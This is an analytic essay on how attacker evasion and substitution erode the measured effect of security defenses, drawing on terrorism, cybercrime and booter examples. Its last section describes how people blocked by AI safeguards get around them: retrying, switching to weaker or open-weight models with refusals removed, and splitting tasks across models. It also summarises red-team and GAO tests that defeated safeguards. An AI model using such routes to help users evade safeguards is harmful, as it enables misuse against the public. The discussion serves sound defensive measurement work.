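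Substitution leaves the local effect alone, but evasion wears it down. One sign that attackers are improving is a shrinking gap between successful attacks. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Patterns in Escalation in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, found that the early gaps between fatal attacks help predict the later pace, both for insurgents in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq and for terrorist groups worldwide. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) gives the curve for the provinces. If g_1 is the time between the first two days on which coalition soldiers died, and g_n is the nth such gap, then

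g_n = g_1·n^(−b)

The gaps shrink if b is positive and lengthen if it is negative. If the first gap is 30 days and b = 0.5, the fourth gap is 15 days and the ninth is 10. An analyst who treated the first two gaps as typical would expect about 14 fatal days in the first year, but the curve implies about 45.

In Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson compares this to the way factories speed up with practice. But the gaps between attacks could also shrink because more fighters joined or more soldiers arrived. The curve also isn't tied to the date of any particular defense, so it doesn't give a value for τ. The value of b can change too. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) fitted the curve to drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where the gaps first shrank quickly and then lengthened. The method is most useful as an early warning, because an analyst can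 plot gaps after only a handful of attacks.

Senders can evade detectors of spam and malicious software by changing a message or program until it gets through. A filter that blocks 90 percent of fraudulent emails at first and loses half its remaining effect every six months would block an average of 85 percent over the first month and 49 percent over the first year. By the end of that year, it would block about 23 percent.

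Detectors used for measurement can fail in the same way, which makes a defense look better than it is. Collier and colleagues compared their honeypot data with attack logs from Webstresser. The honeypots recorded 97 percent of the attacks using three common reflection methods, but only 9 percent of those using a method labeled SUDP. That method was so popular that the honeypots missed two-thirds of Webstresser's probable reflection attacks. If attackers moved half their attacks from the well-covered methods to SUDP, the honeypots would record a 45 percent fall even though the number of attacks had not changed.

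Something similar seems to have happened in 2019. From March, the attack totals that booters reported kept growing while the honeypot counts leveled off. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were moving from reflection to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send traffic straight to the victim. These honeypots cannot detect such direct attacks. Booters have a motive to exaggerate their totals, but without those totals the researchers would have had little sign that the honeypots were missing attacks.

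### Telling evasion from substitution

The email filter has the same first-year average as the defense at the start of this section, 49 percent, but for a different reason. Assuming that nobody blocked by the filter goes elsewhere, the two look like this:

| Months | Filter: local and net effect | Other defense: local effect | Other defense: net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 64% | 90% | 56% |
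| 6 | 45% | 90% | 43% |
| 12 | 23% | 90% | 37% |

For the first six months, the net effects are so similar that an analyst with noisy data might not be able to distinguish them. The local effects diverge quickly, so an analyst who tracks harm at the defended point separately from total harm can tell the two cases apart much sooner.

Attempts on the defended route can also help distinguish evasion from substitution. Attackers who evade the defense keep trying that route and succeed more often, whereas under substitution fewer attackers try it and those who do still mostly fail. A count of blocked attempts cannot distinguish the two, because it falls both when attackers leave and when the defense stops recognizing their attempts. The owner of the email filter would need other data, such as complaints from customers who received fraudulent messages, or a test of the filter against recent messages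 collected elsewhere.

Evasion and substitution can happen at once, as they did after the December 2022 seizures. If each booter counts as a defended point, the 25 that returned under new domains evaded the seizure. But visits to them stayed 80 to 90 percent lower even as attacks recovered, so most of the recovery probably came through substitution. Seizing the new domains faster would have prevented only a small part of it.

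### Choosing when to measure

The time horizon should fit the decision the estimate is meant to inform, rather than the period the data happen to cover. Police often time booter takedowns for Christmas, because attacks usually increase when schoolchildren are on holiday. If the purpose is to have fewer attacks over the holiday, a six-week effect may be enough. If the purpose is to compare a year of takedowns with a year of warning advertisements, the same effect amounts to a 2 to 5 percent reduction in attacks over the year.

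If the data end before the horizon, the analyst should plot the effect for each week or month instead of reporting one average. If the curve is still falling at the last point, the average so far overstates the future effect. The analyst can then extend the curve using several plausible pairs of s_max and τ that fit the early data, and report the resulting range. A defense introduced just before a quiet period will seem to work immediately, so the analyst should also check for seasonal patterns at the start of the plot.

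The same calculation gives a date for measuring again. Suppose the defense at the start of this section is worth keeping only while its current net effect is at least 50 percent. With τ at three months, the effect falls to 50 percent after about four months. If τ could be as short as one month, the effect could fall that far in about six weeks, so the first check should take place by then. Later checks can be further apart if the curve has flattened, but they should continue because slow innovation may not have shown up yet. The analyst should also measure again whenever a new tool or service appears that blocked attackers could use.

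## When to model the attacker's choice instead of assuming a rate

An analyst who applies a fixed substitution rate assumes that the same share of prevented attempts will reappear elsewhere however strong the defense is. But attackers compare targets, so a small improvement at one target may divert none of them, while a slightly larger one diverts them all. If the analyst can list the targets and estimate what each is worth to an attacker, they can model the attacker's choice and calculate the substitution rate from it.

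### Two targets

Suppose an attacker will strike one of two targets. An attack on target A does 80 units of harm on average, allowing for the chance that it fails, and an attack on target B does 50. The attacker knows both figures and wants to do as much harm as possible, so the attacker strikes A. The defender then hardens A until an attack there would do only 20. On a static estimate, harm falls from 80 to 20, or by 75 percent. But B is now the better target, so the attacker switches to B and does 50, which makes the true reduction 37.5 percent.

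The defender had already achieved that reduction when A reached 50. Lowering A from 50 to 20 had no further effect, and any further improvement requires hardening B as well.

The net-effect formula gives the same answer once the attacker has moved. Nobody attacks A now, so the local effect, L, is 100 percent. Every attempt reappears at B, so s is 1, and the relative harm, r, is 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625. The net effect is therefore 1 − 0.625, or 37.5 percent. An analyst who checked only target A would see a 100 percent reduction, more than the predicted 75 percent.

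In this example, s is zero while A stays above 50 and jumps to 1 when A falls below 50. A rate measured on a weak defense would be useless for a stronger version of the same defense.

Few real attackers are so well informed or so consistent. We can instead assume that they choose each target with a probability proportional to the harm they could do there. Before the hardening, they attack A with probability 80 ÷ 130, or 62 percent, and the average harm is 68.5. A static estimate keeps that probability and lowers the harm at A to 20, which brings the average down to 31.5, a reduction of 54 percent. But attackers now choose A with probability 20 ÷ 70, or 29 percent, so the average harm is 41.4 and the true reduction is 39.5 percent.

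| Harm at A after hardening | Picks the best target: static | Picks the best target: true | Chooses in proportion: static | Chooses in proportion: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 19% | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| 50 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 27% | 27% |
| 35 | 56% | 37.5% | 40% | 36% |
| 20 | 75% | 37.5% | 54% | 39.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 37.5% | 72% | 27% |

The last row is correct, although it looks like a mistake. Attackers who choose in proportion still waste some attacks on A after the defender hardens it. If the defender makes A impregnable, those attacks go to B as well. Average harm is lowest when A stands at about 21, and hardening A further increases the harm.

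An analyst can represent attackers between these two types by raising each target's harm to a power before calculating the proportions. A power of 1 gives the proportional attacker, and a very high power gives one who almost always picks the best target. In this example, how carefully attackers choose has little effect on the true reduction when A falls to 20. It stays between about 35 and 40 percent for every power from 1 upward, while the static estimate rises from 54 to 75 percent as the power increases.

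The list of options matters much more. If the analyst has overlooked a target C where an attack would do 70, an attacker who picks the best target attacks C, and the true reduction is only 12.5 percent. Giving up is also an option. If this attacker attacks only when an attack would do at least 60, hardening A to 20 ends the attacks, and the static estimate of 75 percent is too low.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

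Terrorism analysts have argued over whether to model attackers' choices or to assign them probabilities. The US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with event trees, branching diagrams with a probability on every branch, including those for terrorists' decisions. A committee of the National Academies judged this treatment incomplete and advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

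Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), arguing that attack probabilities remain useful and that models of the attacker have their own limits. They called the expected consequences of attacks "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They also saw no fundamental difference between assigning a probability to an attack and assigning one to a flood, since both probabilities depend on what the analyst knows at the time.

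Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, rejected this last claim because attackers may act on information the analyst doesn't have, or on the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the list. He might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem too hard. He would then choose the third, and the top two would have a probability of zero. Another attacker might try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, and then any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct.

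Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, everyone knows that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting each toll to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so a conventional analyst would assume that he will choose B and recommend preparing heavily for it.

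But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, and then he uses it. Otherwise he tries A. Preparing heavily for B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while preparing lightly for both saves 576,000. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can investigate both plans and prefers A if both would work. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

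| What the attacker can find out | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending A heavily is worse than either option in every row. Brown and Cox accept that the conventional analysis gives the right advice in the first row. But a defender who doesn't know which row applies risks 342,000 deaths by following it and at most 144,000 by splitting the budget. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad.

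They also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, since they abandon plans that would fail. Their example is a poor illustration because the better-informed attacker succeeds more often overall. An attacker who can investigate both plans attacks 72 percent of the time and always succeeds, while one who can find out nothing always attacks and succeeds 60 percent of the time.

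Nobody in this example changes plans because of a defense. A second example from Brown and Cox bears directly on substitution, and in particular on relative harm. It uses invented records of about 2,100 attacks:

| Attackers | Success rate, attack A | Success rate, attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |

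B is easier than A for both groups. Elite attackers who switch from A to B succeed 1.8 times as often, and ordinary ones twice as often. B looks harder in the first row only because ordinary attackers made almost all of the attempts on B. An analyst who sees only that row would defend against A and worry little about attackers switching to B, where attacks seem to succeed a quarter as often. If a successful attack does the same harm either way, the first row gives an r of about 0.24, but the true r is around 2. With no diffusion of benefits, the defense would therefore increase harm if more than about half the prevented attacks moved to B.

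Real crime data can lead to the same error. The average loss per burglary at the shop next door reflects the burglars who already target it, and they may be less skilled than those who would switch to it if its neighbor installed a new lock.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cited the evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises. The system's developers found that a naive model that relied heavily on past events could come close to the target of 80 percent accuracy. Such a model may look accurate while missing new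 conflicts, and a fixed substitution rate can fail in the same way when attackers change their behavior.

Brown and Cox are right that a counterexample disproves a general claim, but their examples don't show how often PRA leads to bad decisions in practice. They object that nobody has shown that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives better results than chance, but they report no tests of their own alternatives against real attacks either. Ezell's worry about scale is reasonable, because a robust defense requires a list of what the attacker might know, and for a whole country that list could be very long.

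PRA is still used after the dispute, but in a more limited role. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that PRA results can be highly uncertain and depend on underlying assumptions. It also describes adding decision points to the model when the goal is to choose between options.

### Letting the attacker move second

In a defender-attacker-defender model, the defender invests, the attacker sees at least some of the result and chooses an attack, and the defender responds. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) applies such a model to bioterrorism. It treats both sides' choices as decisions and assigns probabilities only to things neither side controls, such as whether an attack works as planned, whether anyone detects it in time, and how many people it harms.

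The analyst solves the model backwards, first finding the defender's best response to each possible attack, then finding the attack the attacker would choose, and finally comparing investments. Suppose the defender of targets A and B can afford one of three measures. Hardening A lowers the harm there to 20. Hardening both targets lowers the harm at each by 40 percent. A stock of medicine halves the harm wherever the attack happens, because the defender decides where to send it after the attack.

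| Investment | Harm if A is the target | Harm if B is the target | Harm after the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden A | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Harden both | 48 | 30 | 48 |
| Stock medicine | 40 | 25 | 40 |

A static estimate ranks hardening A first because it assumes that the attack will still fall on A. Once the attacker can choose, hardening A ranks last and the medicine ranks first. The defender can direct measures like the medicine after an attack, so the attacker can't avoid them by changing target. He might still avoid the medicine by changing to a weapon whose effects it doesn't treat, if he can find one.

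According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can produce a different ranking of risks and may underestimate the risk. Parnell and colleagues illustrated this with made-up data, so their example shows that the ranking can change, but not how often or by how much. Newswise also quotes them as saying that PRA still has an important role in assessing attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks.

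Models of this kind differ in how capable they assume the attacker is. The model in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* divides a limited biodefense budget to minimize the greatest risk an attacker could create. This is a sensible precaution against a well-informed attacker, but it can direct money toward defending against an attack that nobody wants to carry out.

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise. The analyst simulates the attacker's decision to estimate the probability of each action, then finds the defender's best choice given those probabilities, as described in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025). Suppose an attack on A causes a harm of 80 and an attack on B causes 50. Before the hardening, the simulated attacker strikes A in 80 percent of runs and B in the rest, for an average harm of 74. After the hardening cuts A's harm to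 20, the attacker strikes B in 70 percent of runs, strikes A in 10 percent, and doesn't attack in 20 percent, so the average harm is 37. That is a 50 percent reduction, whereas holding the original probabilities fixed would have given 65 percent.

This keeps the probabilities that Ezell and colleagues wanted, but the analyst has to estimate them again for each defense. The computation can be demanding, and the forecast depends on what the analyst assumes about the attacker's aims. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) tried PRA, game theory and combined methods on the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They concluded that judging how attackers' decisions are distributed is complex, particularly when attackers adapt to the defender's decisions.

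### When attackers invest in beating the defense

In all of these examples, a defense keeps its initial strength. Attackers can also spend money and effort on defeating it, and how much they spend may depend on its strength. Zhuang and Bier (2007) found that when attackers move second, more defense can lead them to try harder, to make up for a lower chance of success, or to try less, because attacking has become less profitable.

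Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, develops this idea in a model of cyberattacks where both sides invest in AI. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀·h(a) / [q₀·h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·x·k)]

Here q₀ is the probability before either side invests, a is the attacker's investment, x is the defender's, and k reflects how much useful information the defender has about attacks. (Bono writes x and k as d and s.) The function h(a) starts at 1 and rises as attackers invest, because better tools make their attacks more potent whether or not there is a defense. The function δ(a) is the effectiveness of each unit of defense. It starts at δ₀ and falls as attackers learn to get around what the defender has built. The fraction of its effectiveness that the defense retains is

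D(a) = δ(a) / δ₀

and the lost fraction, 1 − D(a), is the adversarial discount of the title.

Suppose the probability of a breach starts at 50 percent and the defender invests enough to make δ₀·x·k equal to 9. If attackers don't respond, the probability falls to 9 percent, a reduction of 82 percent. If attackers invest until D is 0.5 and h is 1.5, the probability is 21 percent and the reduction is 57 percent. Multiplying the original reduction by D would be wrong even if h stayed at 1, because halving the defense's effectiveness would then lower the reduction to 69 percent, not 41.

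This is evasion rather than substitution, so it reduces L and leaves s alone.

The model also shows why a stronger defense can attract more effort to defeat it. The amount by which a little more investment by the attacker raises the probability of a breach is proportional to

h′(a)(1 + δ(a)·x·k) + h(a)·|δ′(a)|·x·k

divided by the square of the denominator in the breach equation. The marks on h′ and δ′ mean the rate at which each function changes. The first term is the gain from more potent attacks. The second is the gain from eroding the defense. It is zero when x is zero, because there is nothing to erode, and it grows in proportion to x.

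The denominator also grows with x, so the attacker's total incentive doesn't keep rising. Suppose q₀ is 0.5, and the attacker's first investments raise h by 0.1 per unit and reduce δ at a rate of δ₀ per unit. With no defense, these investments raise the probability of a breach at a rate of 0.025 per unit. When δ₀·x·k is 2, the rate is 0.144, almost six times as high. At 9 it is 0.083, and at 50 it is 0.020, lower than with no defense. So a moderate defense can attract the most effort, while a very strong one may deter attackers from investing. Bono finds the same rise and fall in attackers' best response when erosion is moderately easy. When erosion is very easy, attackers keep investing heavily even against a strong defense.

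Bono's model can't give a value of D for an actual defense because Bono doesn't estimate q₀, h or δ from records of real breaches. The result that both sides settle at a single level of investment depends on the assumed shape of δ. Bono proves it for defenses whose effectiveness falls no faster than 1/(1 + βa), where β sets how easily attackers erode the defense. Bono leaves out more fragile defenses because they can have several outcomes. An analyst can use the equation to see whether to raise or lower an estimate, but needs repeated tests of the defense to learn by how much.

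Bono also considers substitution, though less formally. If attackers pick the organization with the highest expected value, one organization's spending sends them to another, and each spends too much trying not to be the best target. Attackers with much to gain may change method instead of target. If the defender gets good at linking signs of a complex attack across systems, these attackers may switch to simpler attacks that reveal less but are less potent. In that case s would be high and r below 1.

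### Choosing a method

A fixed range for s is better when past cases involve similar attackers with similar goals and alternatives, facing a defense of similar strength. For example, a fixed range suits the subway phone thieves because no analyst could say what each station is worth to them. A range taken from other thefts for resale already reflects thieves' ignorance, habits and laziness, whereas a model would need assumptions about them.

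Modeling the attacker's choice works better than assuming a rate when there are few targets and the analyst can list what each is worth to the attacker. A government dividing guards among a dozen embassies can estimate the harm from an attack on each one, and there may be too few past attacks to give a reliable rate. The model can also show when to stop hardening one embassy and start on the next, which a fixed rate can't do. The analyst should use the attacker's values to predict the choice and the defender's values to count the harm, since the two sides may rank the targets differently.

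The list will never be quite complete, but a red team, whose members play the attacker, can look for options the analyst has missed. The National Academies committee recommended such exercises because a team trying to win for the terrorists helps show how the defender should respond to each kind of attack.

When past cases are a poor match and the targets are hard to list, the analyst can use both methods and treat the results as rough bounds. Suppose a port is considering scanners that would reduce smuggling by 60 percent on a static estimate. The nearest past cases suggest that s·r is between 0.2 and 0.7, which gives a net reduction of 18 to 48 percent. A model in which smugglers always take the best known route gives 10 percent. The analyst would report a range of 10 to 48 percent and add that an unknown route could push the true figure lower. If the scanners must cut smuggling by 30 percent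 to be worth their price, the port should first find out what other routes smugglers could use.

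## Where people blocked by an AI safeguard can go

Safeguards against AI misuse include training a model to refuse, filtering what users type or what the model writes back, and banning accounts. If a safeguard blocks someone seeking harmful help, they can try the same model again, use another company's model, run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), split the task among several models, or do without AI. Researchers have shown that these routes are open and have some evidence on how well they work, but nobody seems to have measured how many blocked people take them.

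The table shows how each route enters the net-effect formula and who could observe it.

| Route | Place in the formula | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Try the same model again | Lowers the local effect, L | The model's developer |
| Use another company's model | Raises the substitution rate, s | The other company, which doesn't know about the refusal |
| Run an open-weight model | Raises s | Usually nobody |
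| Split the task among several models | Lowers L if the safeguarded model supplies some of the parts, raises s if it doesn't | Each company sees only its own part |
| Do without AI | Raises s | Usually nobody until the harm happens |

### Trying the same model again

In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covertly tried to plan attacks using four of the most widely used AI platforms. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), every platform's safeguards responded, but the staff got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

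If a model refuses a user ten times and then gives him everything he wanted, it has refused 91 percent of his requests, and a developer could easily mistake the session for a success. L should therefore count people or tasks rather than requests.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on making open-weight models harder to tamper with, cites research in which 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information (information with both harmless and harmful uses) despite safeguards. The figure doesn't show whether these people met few refusals or got around many.

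Bans have a similar weakness, since a banned user can try to open another account. In 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence network, probably based there, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. This is evasion, since the network kept using the same tool.

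### Using another company's model

Changing companies helps a blocked person most if the next model has weaker safeguards, and some models have much weaker ones. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies for FAR.AI, a safety research organization, in July 2026. They tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations of mostly public methods for getting past safeguards. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of these areas.

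Timm and colleagues found universal combinations for two of the models, at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. They found none for the other two, and could only estimate the least an attacker would probably have to spend. The cost of defeating the safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among the four models. They warn that people stopped by one model "could potentially shop around" for another.

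If attackers always chose the least protected model, improving the best-protected one would do little to reduce harm. All four are flagship models, so the relative harm, r, is probably close to 1 for any task they can all do. But FAR.AI tested models rather than users, and s could still be low if few people look for a weaker safeguard.

The alternatives also depend on the kind of harm. Ten expert-designed combinations were universal for biology in an older version of one company's model. None were in the newer version, although the other areas were about as exposed as before or more so. Someone planning a cyberattack would therefore gain more by switching to the newer version than someone asking about a pathogen.

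GAO got past the safeguards of all four platforms it tested, while FAR.AI found no universal combination for two models from the same companies. These results are compatible because GAO needed only one plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI was looking for methods that work on most requests in an area and left out methods that adapt to the model's answers. The companies may also have changed their models between the two tests. A good result in a test like FAR.AI's therefore doesn't show that L is 100 percent.

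### Running an open-weight model

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model, and they can often undo its training to refuse. They may not have to do this themselves, because other people publish copies with the refusals removed, as *Decoy Direction Optimization* points out.

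Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government, was less severe and called the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

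Simple techniques defeated the safeguards on the next version, GLM-5.3, between 64 and 100 percent of the time in tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same techniques failed against safeguarded models from Anthropic, which published the tests and competes with Z.ai.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release openly. For blocked people who switch to an open-weight model, r therefore depends mainly on how capable that model is.

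Researchers usually express the difference in capability as a delay. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find when a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, first scored as high. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's estimates since 2025, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives its latest estimate for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate for general ability.

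| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The CAISI gaps are the times between the release of GLM-5.2 and the releases of the closed models CAISI found most similar to it. These gaps suggest that open-weight models are closer to the leading models in cyber ability than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite.

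GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models also varied with the type of task. AISI found that it did about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require many steps, it performed like a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

A gap in general scores can be misleading about a particular harm. The leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing it. For someone who wants an exploit, the model may be further behind than its general score suggests.

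### How the gap limits a safeguard

Suppose a closed model is the first that can do some dangerous task, and an open-weight model can do it six months later. From then on, anyone able to run the open-weight model can get the same help without the safeguard, so the safeguard can keep that ability out of reach for at most about six months. Suppose also that it blocks 90 percent of harmful use, and that nobody it blocks finds a substitute in the first six months but everyone does afterwards. Its average net reduction in harmful use over two years is then 0.9 × 6 ÷ 24, or 22.5 percent.

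For this purpose, the gap should run from the closed model's release to the release of the open-weight model that matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about as high as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Raschka's figure of 93 days, as of December 3, includes the 29 days after Kimi's release. No open-weight model had yet matched the newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, so nobody knew how long that gap would be.

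In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already caught up. In September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong exploit-building abilities.

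The delay was still useful, because defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Someone still has to fix each flaw, but a fix makes the software safer from attackers using any model, which is a form of diffusion. AISI calls this kind of delay "preparation time".

The gap gives only a loose limit on how long a safeguard stays useful, because attackers may not need an open-weight model equal to the safeguarded one. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. When a lagging model can already do a task this well, r is close to 1 whatever the gap. Another company may also offer the same ability before an open-weight model does, with weaker safeguards.

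The gap can also shrink if a leading developer fails to protect its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which can help others reproduce the models' capabilities.

But many people may have to wait longer than the gap implies. Someone with only a home computer needs a smaller model, and in August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year. Developers can also delay the release of open-weight models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Past gaps also may not predict future ones. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that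 closed models made in April 2026.

### Splitting the task among several models

A blocked user may be able to get help with harmless-looking parts of a task from a strong safeguarded model and use a weak open-weight one for the rest. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), using 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They chose questions that weak models usually got wrong and a safety-trained model refused, but that strong models got right when they didn't refuse.

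When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it answered correctly 1.3 percent of the time. The best of several standard methods for getting past refusals raised this to 18.7 percent. Splitting the task raised it to 50.6 percent, because GPT-5 answered almost half of the partial questions.

If a strong model without safeguards would have answered nearly all the questions correctly, splitting recovered about half of the help lost to refusals. That suggests an r of about 0.5, or somewhat less after allowing for lucky guesses. For a user with only the weak model, r on these questions would be close to zero, since that model did little better than guessing.

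These values apply only to hard questions. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept about 1 percent, partly because weak models could answer many of the others. The questions tested knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

Splitting is hard to detect because no single request looks dangerous. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers track each user's requests over time, but users could spread their requests over several accounts.

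### Doing without AI, or giving up

Some people can get what they want without AI, and the help they lose may have been worth little. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards are enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests. A model that refuses those tasks may have a high L, but its refusals prevent little harm.

The evidence on poisons and biological weapons is mostly anecdotal. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make them in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. The subheading of Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. If so, r is close to 1 for anyone prepared to read them, and a refusal achieves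 little because the model would not have added much to what the books provide.

Some blocked people may give up even when switching looks easy, as most of one booter's customers seem to have done when they could no longer pay through PayPal.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the largest study of ordinary cybercriminals, also found less use of AI than many people feared. It drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and new members valued the friendships and identity they gained by learning from other hackers as much as the knowledge. Most criminals who did adopt AI used mainstream products, and Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging evidence that safeguards were helping to stop new kinds of harm from growing.

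This suggests that many low-skill users wouldn't search hard for another model. But if they go back to ready-made scripts, the crime still happens, so a low rate of switching between models doesn't guarantee that the safeguard prevents much crime. Hughes and colleagues also left out organized crime groups and governments, and their paper appeared months before GLM-5.3.

People who switch to a weaker model after being blocked may not get much help from it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that a small open-weight model without safeguards gave more help than most safety-trained models, but even the most helpful models rarely provided anything better than basic information from the internet. A safeguard is probably most likely to stop beginners who need a strong model to do most of the work. Experts can make better use of a weak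 model, but they needed less help to begin with.

### What developers learn about their own users

The best direct evidence of switching comes from developers' threat reports on misuse they have detected. In one case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* says the same user later returned for help polishing a status report that appeared to describe the campaign in progress.

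Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the operators had probably used Chinese models running on their own computers. OpenAI's researchers traced hashtags from the status report to posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The attempt clearly reappeared elsewhere, but calculating r from it would require knowing how effective the campaign would have been with ChatGPT's help.

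OpenAI learned of the switch only because the user returned. If the user had also polished the status report with a local model, the company's records would have contained only the refusal.

The same user's behavior fits a broader pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes how malicious users may work with different models at different stages of an operation. Some may have done so from the start because it was cheaper or more convenient, so their use of a second model counts toward s only if a safeguard led them to it.

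Suppose a company refuses 100 malicious users, of whom 20 keep trying and failing and 80 never return. The company's records would be the same whether those 80 all gave up (s = 0) or all went elsewhere (s = 0.8).

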